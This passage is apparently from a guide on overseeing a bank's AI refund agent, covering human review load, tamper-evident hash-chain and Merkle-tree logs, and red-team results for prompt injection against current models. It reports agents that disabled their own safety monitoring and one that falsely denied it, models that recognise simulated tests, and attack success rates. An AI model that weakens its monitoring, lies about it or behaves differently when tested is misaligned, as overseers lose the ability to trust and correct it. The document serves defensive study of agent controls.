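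Unlike a programmer, a refund reviewer at a bank answers one narrow question all day, with practice and a supervisor, which could make the reviewer either more alert or more mechanical. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing a program's suggestions also hold for an agent's actions. The bank should therefore measure how well its own reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends planting proposals with material errors among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. If reviewers approve the planted errors, the agent has more autonomy than the bank's policy states.

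Some warning signs can be found without planting errors for reviewers to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. It also recommends designing the job so that nothing rewards approval by default. A bank that ranks its reviewers by refunds cleared per hour rewards exactly that, because approving is usually quicker than investigating.

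### Sending people fewer requests

An organisation can safely reduce approval requests by limiting what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Within the sandbox, the agent can change files in its workspace without asking.

Users who get tired of approval prompts often grant blanket permission, which stops the interruptions but leaves the agent just as able to do damage. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Blanket approval also played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

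A policy gate can reduce reviewers' workload by choosing which requests they see. Suppose the bank's agents make 1,000 requests a day, of which 5 are harmful. If tired reviewers see all 1,000 and catch 40% of the harmful ones, 3 get through. Suppose instead that the gate refers only 50 requests, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones, and the less hurried reviewers catch 90% of those 4. The gate misses 1 and the reviewers miss an average of 0.4, so an average of 1.4 get through.

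In general, if H requests are harmful, the gate refers a share g of them and reviewers catch a share c of what they see, the number that get through is

H × (1 − g × c).

| Harmful requests that reviewers see | Share they catch | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 40% | 3.0 |
| 4 of 5 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 4 of 5 | 40% | 3.4 |
| 2 of 5 | 90% | 3.2 |

The result assumes that the gate selects well and that a lighter load makes reviewers more careful. If the gate refers only 2 of the 5, the bank is slightly worse off than before, however careful its reviewers are. If it refers 4, the bank is still worse off unless the lighter load makes reviewers more careful, because they have to catch more than half of those 4 for the change to help.

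Reviewers should make somewhat better decisions when they receive fewer requests. One person working eight hours has 29 seconds for each of 1,000 requests but more than nine minutes for each of 50. The reviewer also has more reason to expect a harmful request when one in 12 or 13 is harmful instead of one in 200. But fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote their own rules received fewer prompts about actions that exceeded the agent's task than people using other designs, yet they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that ran, users had approved 133. Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 left the decision until the agent asked.

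Turan models the trade-off with a simulated reviewer who tires as referrals increase. Safety rises and then falls as the gate refers more actions, so referring everything is not the safest policy. Turan built the fatigue into the model, so the result shows the effects of fatigue but not how quickly real people tire.

The bank could avoid the trade-off by hiring more reviewers. Twenty people could spend the same nine minutes on each of the 1,000 requests, and if they also caught 90% of the harmful ones, only 0.5 a day would get through. The gate achieves much of that benefit with one person. However, these counts ignore how much money each harmful request loses. If the one that the gate misses is a £40 refund, the bank can absorb the loss, but a gate that regularly missed the largest losses could lose the bank more money than the tired reviewers would, even if it let fewer harmful requests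 through.

A bank may need to refer many more cases to human reviewers with one agent than with another of similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Accountability and blame

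The bank might keep its reviewers even if a test with planted errors showed that they caught nothing the gate would have missed. Customers who dispute a decision can reach someone with the authority to explain and change it, and some legal duties require a person's signature whether or not that person improves accuracy. A named person also has a reason to push for repairs when the agent keeps making the same mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accordingly recommends that automated monitoring direct people's attention to the cases that need judgement but leave the verdict with a named person.

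One objection to requiring a clerk's approval is that it gives the bank someone to blame. A clerk with 29 seconds per request does not really decide anything, but the record shows the clerk's name beside the payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists the ways a human reviewer can be ineffective: the person sees too little, arrives too late, cannot spare the effort to check or has no authority to stop the action. In each case, whoever designed the process made the important decision. Shah and Kathrotia also distinguish finding the technical cause of a failure from assigning legal or organisational responsibility, which no log can do by itself.

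The objection is right about hurried approvals, but the case for accountability still holds because the accountable person need not be the reviewer who approves the request. American Banker asks whether a bank could name the individual, rather than the committee, who answers for the ongoing performance of each agent in its critical processes. That individual could answer for the £100 limit, the number of reviewers and what their screens show. The reviewer would answer only for judging what the screen showed, and would need the power to refuse a request or stop the agent without being penalised for slowing the queue. If a reviewer approved the £140 refund because the screen omitted an earlier payment for the same fee, the named individual should have to explain the loss.

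## What makes a log tamper-evident, and what must it record?

If a £140 refund turns out to be bad, whether the reviewer or the named individual should answer for it depends on what the reviewer's screen showed that day. Either of them might later want to change the record, and some employees have administrator access to the log. The bank therefore needs a log that reveals later changes. The log must also record the right facts, because even an unaltered log can't settle the question if it omits what the screen showed.

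### Chaining entries with hashes

A hash, also called a digest, is the short fingerprint that can tie an approval to a file's exact bytes. A hash function computes it from data of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Storing a hash beside each entry would not be enough, because anyone who edited the entry could also recompute its hash. A hash chain makes each hash depend on everything before it:

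h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i),

where e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, which is the word "GENESIS" in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026).

Suppose the refund log contains three entries. The hashes here are invented and only four characters long.

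| i | Entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D-7731: refused £40 to card K-55208 | 3f9a |
| 2 | D-8120: paid £140 to card K-71830, approved by P. Novak | c417 |
| 3 | D-7731: paid £40 to card K-90417 | 08de |

Novak approves the £140 without reading the screen and later changes the name in entry 2 to a colleague's. When an auditor's program replays the chain, it hashes 3f9a with the edited entry and gets 71b2, which does not match the stored c417. The program can report the position of this first mismatch. If Novak also replaces c417 with 71b2, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because its stored hash, 08de, was computed from c417. To hide the edit, Novak would have to recompute every later hash as well.

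Unfortunately, that is easy. The hash function is public, and a laptop can recompute a long chain in seconds.

### Heads that someone else holds

The latest hash in a chain, called its head, depends on every entry in the log. If Novak rewrites everything from entry 2 onwards, the new chain is consistent but its head is no longer 08de. Only someone who kept the old head can detect the change. Removing the latest entries is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain after Novak deletes entry 3.

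*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the head at intervals or stores it with a separate service. A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved a value. It adds little if the key is kept on the log server, where an intruder could use it to sign a new head. The signature on an old head also stays valid after a deletion, so Novak could delete entry 3 and present the signed head from entry 2. The bank should send each head, the number of entries and the time to someone the log's administrators cannot overrule, such as internal audit, for safekeeping.

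The interval between heads determines how much an intruder can rewrite unnoticed, so hourly heads leave up to an hour of entries exposed. Where the risk is high, *AuthGuard-R* suggests lodging a head after every privileged action.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare places to store the heads of a hash chain. They consider a chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. A time-stamping authority or a shared public log may be cheapest for two organisations that have already agreed on an auditor. A public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have no intermediary they both trust. Publishing one head there for every 100 entries costs about $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The refund agent does not need a blockchain, because a bank and its supervisor have intermediaries they both trust. *Mandato* (2026) plans to have an EU-recognised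 provider seal and time-stamp its checkpoints, because EU law then presumes that they are intact.

In tests on synthetic data, *Agent Flight Recorder* detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms, and added a median of 48 microseconds per entry. The mathematics predicts perfect detection, so this result mainly shows that the code works. The guarantee covers only entries written before an intruder takes over the machine. After that, the intruder can log false entries, which the chain will preserve in the same way as true ones.

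### Merkle trees

Suppose an auditor holds the latest head and wants proof that entry 2 belongs to a log of a million entries. With a chain, the auditor needs every later entry to recompute the head. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. For four entries:

h_12 = H(h_1 ‖ h_2)

h_34 = H(h_3 ‖ h_4)

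head = H(h_12 ‖ h_34)

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the bank sends the auditor the entry, h_1 and h_34. The auditor hashes the entry to get h_2, combines it with h_1 to get h_12, combines that with h_34, and compares the result with the lodged head. This is called an inclusion proof.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries (about 2²⁰), that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The proof contains only hashes of other customers' entries, so the auditor can't read those entries from it.

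The saving grows with the size of the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a version called a history tree. For a log of 80 million events, it produced a proof of about 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. The operator can also use a history tree to prove that a later head extends an earlier one, without resending the log. Auditors need this proof because a dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log and show each to a different auditor. In Crosby and Wallach's design, auditors compare the heads they receive and demand proof that these belong to a single history.

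The bank can also use the tree to prove that a search result is complete. Suppose each branch records the largest refund beneath it, and the hashes cover those amounts. When an auditor asks for all refunds above £100, the bank returns them with proof that the branches it left out contain none. Without that proof, the bank could return only genuine entries and still omit embarrassing ones.

### Write-once storage

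Write-once storage prevents records from being overwritten or deleted, usually until a set date. It is one of the two options under the SEC's rule for brokers. A hash chain, by contrast, only reveals changes and cannot restore the original text of an altered entry.

The weakness of write-once storage is that an outsider has to trust it. Crosby and Wallach point out that its security depends on correct operation. An administrator may have configured it badly or set the retention date too early. The two methods work well together because the bank can keep the entries in write-once storage, so that the originals survive, and give the heads to internal audit, so that nobody has to trust the storage.

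### What should each entry contain?

For the £140 refund, the complete record might look like this:

| Field | Content for D-8120 | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier and sequence number | D-8120, entries 1 to 9 | Which entries belong to this decision, and is one missing? |
| Time | 9 May, 14:02:31, from the bank's clock | Did the approval come before the payment? |
| Versions | Model, prompt, gate rules and fee schedule | Which rules applied that day? |
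| Data retrieved | References to the email and both fee records, with their hashes | What did the model read? |
| Proposed call | Refund £140 to K-71830 | What did the model ask for? |
| Gate decision | Referred: over £100; other checks passed | Which control acted, and why? |
| Approver | P. Novak's signed approval and a copy of the screen | Who agreed, and on what evidence? |
| Call that ran | Refund £140 to K-71830 | Did anything change after approval? |
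| Result | Payment reference, or an error message | Did the money move? |

The format that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose also has most of these fields, and it includes the prompt shown to the approver. The copy of the screen would show whether the earlier payment was visible, which would settle the dispute over the £140 refund.

Version numbers in the log help the bank correct faults that affect many customers. If the refund agent used last year's fee schedule for a week, the bank could search for that version, find everyone the agent wrongly refused and pay them.

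The case identifier links the rest of the record. To fix the lender's untraceable tool-call logs, Guda and colleagues made the identifier mandatory on every tool call, which required changing the tools. Internal audit could then rebuild the full sequence of calls for any case from its identifier alone. With an index on the identifier, the work an audit takes depends on the size of the case rather than the size of the log.

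A log is much easier to search when it stores information in separate fields instead of free text. In one test, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked up decisions by guardrails, the checks on an agent's actions. All the results were relevant when they searched the structured fields, but only 1.3% were when they searched the text.

Even a complete log of tool calls omits what happens between them. Agent software may shorten a long conversation and drop a customer's instruction, or save a false claim to memory and retrieve it a week later. Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 test sequences, half of them with planted faults of this kind. They detected 16.7% of the faults from a log of tool calls alone, and 98.3%, with no false alarms, from records of every transfer of information into and out of the model's input, memory and tools. They planted the kinds of fault that their record format was designed to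 capture, so the detection rate would probably be lower for faults that nobody anticipated. The records are small, at about 524 bytes each.

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the log because it varies between models and versions, it may contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to record it.

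The log also does not prove why the model acted. In the earlier example of the refused loan, the stated reason might be insufficient income when a mismatch between two addresses had caused the refusal.

The bank can test the explanation by rerunning the case with matching addresses and everything else unchanged. It needs many runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If most refusals become approvals, the mismatch affected the decision, whatever reason the model gave. The test also requires the exact input and model version, which is another reason to log both. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the bank can no longer run the test.

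A model's written reasoning may become less useful as models change. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored compared with earlier models. Investigators may still find useful leads in written reasoning. A bank that keeps it should label it as model output and store it apart from the facts that other software recorded.

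### Checking that a case is complete

Guda and colleagues define five conditions that the log must satisfy for a case c:

- **C1, continuity:** every entry carries the case identifier, and the sequence numbers have no gaps.
- **C2, least privilege:** every tool call used a capability that the agent's role and workflow allowed.
- **C3, current policy:** every policy the agent used was approved and in force at that moment.
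- **C4, redaction:** the model received only redacted fields, with no personal identifiers.
- **C5, reconstruction:** the entries are enough to recover the tools, policy, redaction and factors behind the decision.

A case is compliant if all five hold, which they write as

Φ(c) = C1(c) ∧ C2(c) ∧ C3(c) ∧ C4(c) ∧ C5(c).

Their algorithm needs only the case identifier. In simplified form:

```
function check_case(c):
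    entries = log.fetch(c)
    if there are no entries:                      return FAILED
    if a number is missing or an entry malformed: return FAILED
    if no entry records a policy:                 return INCOMPLETE
    if the model received unredacted data:        return FAILED
    if there is no decision or no tool call:      return INCOMPLETE
    if the entries do not link up:                return INCOMPLETE
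    if any of C1 to C5 does not hold:             return INCOMPLETE
    return COMPLETE
```

The check runs before the lender finalises a decision. Any result except COMPLETE sends the case to a person, so an incomplete record can't lead to an automatic refusal. The refund agent would need a slightly different order because its payment is itself a tool call. The bank would have to check the record up to the approval before releasing the money.

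Guda and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns COMPLETE if and only if Φ(c) holds. The proof is short. If all five conditions hold, none of the earlier lines applies and the function reaches the end. If one fails, at least one line catches it. Since the algorithm tests the conditions almost directly, the difficult part is making sure that the log reflects what happened. The theorem depends on five assumptions about that:

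1. Every tool call and every model call passes through the controls that log it. Guda and colleagues regard a call that bypasses them as the main practical danger.
2. The entries contain every field that the conditions test.
3. The components that judge permissions, policy status and redaction are right. If a redaction filter misses a name, the check accepts the filter's mistake.
4. The extraction and redaction software runs inside the territory where the data must stay.
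5. Nobody can alter or delete entries undetected. The theorem takes this for granted, so the chain and the lodged heads have to provide it.

The theorem concerns "reconstructability, not substantive correctness", so a complete record can still describe a wrong decision. The lender's record had every entry but the wrong policy status. The system listed the superseded policy as approved because its replacement was still waiting for a reviewer's sign-off. Guda and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person whenever a newer version is waiting for approval.

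### Entries that never reach the log

Hashes protect only the entries that software manages to write. Jing found that the log recorded every action when one program used it at a time. With two programs writing at once, 9.66% of records were lost, rising to 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, and no error message appeared. Twelve lines were also damaged, and the program that read the log skipped malformed lines without a warning.

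Jing fixed this with a lock that lets one program write at a time and a command that forces each record onto the disk. Losses fell to zero in five repetitions at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A bank that tested its log with a single copy of the refund agent would miss the fault, which appears only when several copies run together.

A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was never added, because the omission leaves no mismatch. It can also make an accident look like tampering, since the chain breaks if two writers attach entries to the same previous entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids such breaks by sending all entries through one writer, but Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise that every event reaches that writer.

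The bank can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a record that other software keeps. If the payment system lists 412 refunds for the day and the log lists 409, three entries are missing from the log. Refused calls produce no payment, so the gate must keep its own count of them.

Guda and colleagues log a tool call before running it and log the result afterwards, so a crash in between leaves a record of the call without a result, rather than no record. If the log cannot accept the first entry, the gate should refuse the call.

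### The agent's access to its own monitoring

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work and that one had falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent can weaken monitoring only if its permissions let it change the monitoring system.

The refund agent can't change how its actions are logged, because it can't edit files or settings. A coding agent that maintains the refund software is a greater risk, because it could remove the line that writes the log while tidying up the program. The bank should require approval from outside the development team for any change to logging or alerts. The log store should let the agent's surrounding software add entries but not edit or delete them, and the agent should have no access to the store.

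Shah and Kathrotia use a separate store of this kind, and have ordinary code write the entries because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They acknowledge that an attacker may still steer the agent onto a route that isn't logged, or flood the log with events. The bank can at least detect when logging stops. Once an hour, it could send the gate a harmless call that the gate must refuse, and raise an alarm if no entry appears.

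A model provider's monitoring can supplement the bank's own, but the bank should check what it covers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* states that the system does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of the company's interfaces. It also advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions, because monitoring can miss problems.

### Keeping records and erasing them

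A hash chain reveals changes to a log but does not encrypt its contents, so if the bank stored Orla's email there, anyone who can open the log can read about her hip operation. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by role and keeping only the evidence that an investigation needs.

The bank must also reconcile rules that require it to keep records for months or years with EU data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. That right has exceptions, including for records that EU or national law requires the bank to keep, so the conflict is greatest once the required period ends or when the log contains more than the law demands. But if the bank removes Orla's entry from the middle of a chain, the chain no longer verifies.

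The bank can avoid this by keeping the contents outside the chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the chain holds a hash of each entry's contents, along with a few details such as the time and the tool's name. The encrypted contents are stored separately, so deleting them leaves the chain intact. Backups and write-once storage may still hold copies that nobody can delete, but destroying the encryption key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once.

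Erasing log entries by deleting their key works only if each case has its own random key. *Agent Flight Recorder* instead derives each entry's key from a master secret. This lets an operator give an auditor the keys to selected entries only, but deleting a key would not erase the entry, because anyone with the master secret could derive the key again.

Destroying the key also leaves the hash of the contents in the chain. Refund entries follow a fixed format with few possible amounts and dates, so someone could hash likely combinations until one matched Orla's. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, which nobody can test this way without the key. If the bank uses them for the contents too, it has to destroy that key as well. Even then, the time and case number may identify her, and an unencrypted copy may remain in someone's inbox. EU law does not state that destroying a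 key counts as erasure, so the bank takes some legal risk by relying on this method.

Crosby and Wallach offer a tidier way to delete entries whose retention period has ended. Their tree lets an operator delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. A bank could label each entry with the date its retention period ends, then delete a branch once the latest date in it has passed.

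### Reading the log in time

Crosby and Wallach stress that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. The same is true of losses. Suppose a fault in the function that finds duplicate charges causes r wrong refunds an hour, averaging £a each, and t hours pass before someone stops the agent. The bank pays out

r × a × t.

If an agent issues 50 wrong refunds an hour at £40 each, the bank pays out £2,000 an hour. Staff who review the log once a day may find the fault only after the bank has paid £48,000. With the same entries and hashes, hourly review would limit the loss to about £2,000, provided staff stop the agent at once.

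Automated monitoring shortens the delay but may not remove it. OpenAI warns that its monitoring runs separately from the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitoring flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo the action. This is another reason to hold refunds in a queue before sending them.

Software should alert staff to anything urgent, such as a burst of refunds for one fee, repeated refusals in one case, a head that doesn't match or a payment with no log entry. If the alert arrives at two in the morning and the person on duty has no authority to stop the agent, any wrong refunds will continue until someone with that authority starts work.

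## What can red-team testing show?

Red-team testers look for faults before launch and again whenever the system changes, whereas staff who read the log find a fault only after it has begun to do damage. New York's Part 500 requires banks to hire testers once a year, and the OCC's framework lists testing as a component, but neither defines a good result for an agent. A test in which no attack succeeds may mean that the controls are strong or that the testers did not try very hard.

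### Testing the whole system and its parts

Model developers measure how often a model follows injected instructions, but the bank needs to know how often a hostile email moves money or data. If the model proposes a payment to a stranger's card and the gate refuses it, the bank loses nothing. But the bank can lose money even when the model works as intended, if a fault in the refund record lets two copies of the agent pay the same dispute.

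Testing only the whole system can hide a weak part. Suppose testers send 300 hostile emails and no money moves. If the model ignored 288 of them, the gate refused only 12 calls, and the bank has little idea what would happen if its next model proposed more. Testers should therefore record where each attack stopped. They should also send forbidden calls directly to the gate, bypassing the model, as Jing's benchmark did. The gate is ordinary code, so testers learn more by varying a call than by repeating it. They might try £100.01 without approval, a negative amount, or a dispute that belongs to another customer.

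Testing the gate directly also avoids the problem that recent models may behave better when they recognise a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. If the refund agent's model can tell that customers are invented, tests that use them may understate the risk.

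### A test plan for the refund agent

The bank should write its plan before testing starts, so that nobody can redefine failure afterwards. Jing finalized the benchmark before evaluating any version of the system, and recorded each case's correct decision separately from the system's decision.

| Part of the plan | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
| Forbidden outcomes | Money goes to a card that did not pay the disputed fee; one dispute produces two refunds; a refund above £100 leaves without approval; one customer's details reach another; a tool call leaves no log entry |
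| Testers' access | One group has a customer account and an email address; another also has the prompt, the gate's rules and the reason for each refusal |
| Attempts | 300 different prepared emails, then up to 500 attempts at each forbidden outcome by testers who change their approach after each failure |
| Evidence of success | Records in the test payment system, the outgoing mail and the log |
| Ordinary work | 300 legitimate complaints, to measure the false denial rate |
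| Retesting | Prepared emails after every change to the model, prompt, tools, rules or fee schedule; adaptive testers after a new model or tool, and at least once a year |

The agent's own reply can be false, so it is not on the list of evidence. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted most attacks as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. They still recorded thousands of successes.

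Testers' access affects the results, so the bank should report that access beside every rate. Giving testers the gate's rules saves them the time a real attacker would spend working them out. It also keeps the bank from relying on secrecy, since a former employee may already know the rules.

The bank also needs to retest when it has changed nothing itself. Jing points out that the companies hosting models may alter them without notice. Running the prepared emails every month could reveal such a change.

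### Why fixed attacks wear out

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the published results for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, tests agents with hostile text that its designers wrote in advance and placed in the data that tools return. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 such fixed attacks no longer worked on the newest leading models. A near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a current model would withstand a determined attacker.

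Real attackers can study a defence and adapt to it. In 2025, researchers who tested defences with adaptive attacks overturned many published claims of near-total protection. The zero attack success rates for CaMeL and FIDES are more convincing than the same result for a trained model or a filter, because code blocks the forbidden action however the attacker words the text. But those results came from fixed attacks, which do not show what an adaptive attacker could achieve with the actions that the policies permit.

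A fixed set of attacks is still good for retesting. If the refund agent resists all 300 prepared emails in March but only 290 in April, something has probably changed for the worse, and staff can look at the ten failures.

### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several model developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email. They could see the preceding conversation and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take.

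Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were much higher when counted by scenario. Excluding a trial round of four scenarios, participants made Claude Opus 4.5 fail in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it only if it seemed to work, so the second figure partly measures how well they chose which attacks to submit.

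These models are now about a year old. The organisers have kept running the competition, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But that figure comes from replaying old attacks, so it has the same weakness as a score on AgentDojo.

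### Automated attackers on current models

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the human attackers with 16 cooperating agents, which shared 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the share of scenarios in which they succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash was a weaker attacker than Gemini 4 Argon.

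| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

A bank that tested Gemini 4 Argon with a weaker attacker would have found no successful attacks. A stronger attacker, given about twice as many attempts, succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The weaker attacker succeeded in 8% of scenarios when it could read the model's reasoning.

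The refund agent's loss rate would not be 34%, even with the same model, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. They also chose mostly harmless target actions, to measure whether a model follows injected instructions at all. A model might resist obviously harmful requests more often. In a smaller test, they left the outside defences on around Gemini 3.6 Flash, and an attacker built on GLM-5.3 succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each. The two tests used different attackers and scenarios, so the difference between their results does not measure how much the defences helped.

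### A benchmark for financial agents

The refund agent's most likely attacker is a dishonest customer, but in AgentDojo the user is honest and the attacker is a third party. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks in which the user's request itself is dishonest, using 31 scenarios from lending, insurance, payments and other financial work. In each scenario the agent can change a database, so software can check whether a forbidden change happened instead of relying on the agent's reply.

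The scenarios contain 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations, such as a way to get a fraudulent claim approved. For each weakness, Yang and colleagues prepared eight attacks and one legitimate request, which makes 963 cases. They tested ten models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
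| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted slightly more attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but attackers exploited more of its weaknesses. The first column might matter more to a bank that expects many routine attempts, and the second to one worried about a patient attacker. Both models have since been superseded and the set of attacks is fixed, so the figures are more useful for comparing measures than for choosing a model.

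Yang and colleagues used both attacks and legitimate requests to test three guard models, which are separate models that flag suspicious requests. Testing with attacks alone would have missed the false alarms. LLaMA Guard 4 caught 61.1% of attacks but also flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests (43.9%) than of attacks (37.4%).

### What a success rate means

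Suppose that all 300 prepared emails fail against the refund agent. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been unlucky. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

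For 300 attempts without a success, the upper bound is about 1%. The bank would need about 3,000 such attempts to lower it to 0.1%. The 12 calls that reached the gate in the earlier example give an upper bound of 22%, even if they are a fair sample of the forbidden calls a model might propose.

A low success rate per attempt, p, is little reassurance when an attacker can keep trying. By the same formula, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n.

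| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost certain |

When some attacks succeed, the bank should report a confidence interval along with the success rate. Jing reports that 7.7% of 117 attacks succeeded against the full system with its sandbox, which gives a 95% interval of 4.1% to 14.0%. The success rate was 22.2% against the gate that accepted only typed requests, but that test used just 18 attacks, so the interval is 9.0% to 45.2%. The bank could not tell from so few attacks whether that gate stops about 90% of them or only about 55%.

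### Why real attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance and that no attempt affects another. Real attacks break both assumptions.

Some targets are much weaker than others. If every FinVault attack had the same 6.7% chance of succeeding against Claude Haiku 4.5, eight attacks on a given weakness would have a 43% chance of exploiting it at least once. The actual figure was 26%, because the successes clustered on the same weaknesses. The competition shows the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts. If these had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success. Participants succeeded in 13, but they did not spread their attempts evenly, so this comparison is rough. Clustering makes the average target safer than the formula predicts, but it doesn't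 help the bank much, since an attacker who finds a weak spot will keep exploiting it.

Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. The target resisted in 35% of scenarios when the attacker had no stored strategies, but in only 5% when the attacker could save what had worked and use it in later scenarios.

A successful attack can also work again. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT families. An attacker might need 200 attempts to find an attack that works against a model with a 0.5% failure rate, but repeating that attack could then have a 50% chance of success.

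Test emails can be less varied than they look. In the competition, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If the bank's 300 emails are rewordings of five ideas, they provide far less evidence than 300 independent attempts, and the 1% bound is too low. The bank should count distinct approaches as well as emails, and apply the bound only to attacks like those it tried.

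### Finding defects in the controls

For a team building controls, the defects that tests expose may be more useful than the rates. Jing's tests exposed four, none of which design review had found:

- A programming error made the gate refuse every request of two kinds.
- The log lost records when several programs wrote to it at once.
- The agent could alter a file after approval and still run it.
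- The agent could use one approval repeatedly.

Overall scores concealed two of the faults. The programming error made the system look stricter because the software treated the error as a refusal. The reusable approval looked like another passed test until Jing tried to use it again. Reading the gate's decisions would not have been enough to catch such faults, so Jing recommends tests that carry out the action against a decoy.

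Red-team tests can contain mistakes. Five of Jing's 122 disguised commands could not have run on any system, so Jing left them out instead of counting them as blocked by the gate. In other runs, some attacks never reached the agent, and the scoring program counted ordinary words in a reply as a refusal. A bank can catch this kind of error by running each attack against a copy of the agent with the controls switched off, because an attack that fails there too is not evidence that the controls work.

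Red-team testing is weakest against failures that nobody thought to forbid. The problem with the lender's superseded policy involved no attacker and moved no money, and only an audit revealed it. The bank could now add "the agent refuses a customer whom the bank owes" to its forbidden outcomes, but only because someone else had already found the problem.

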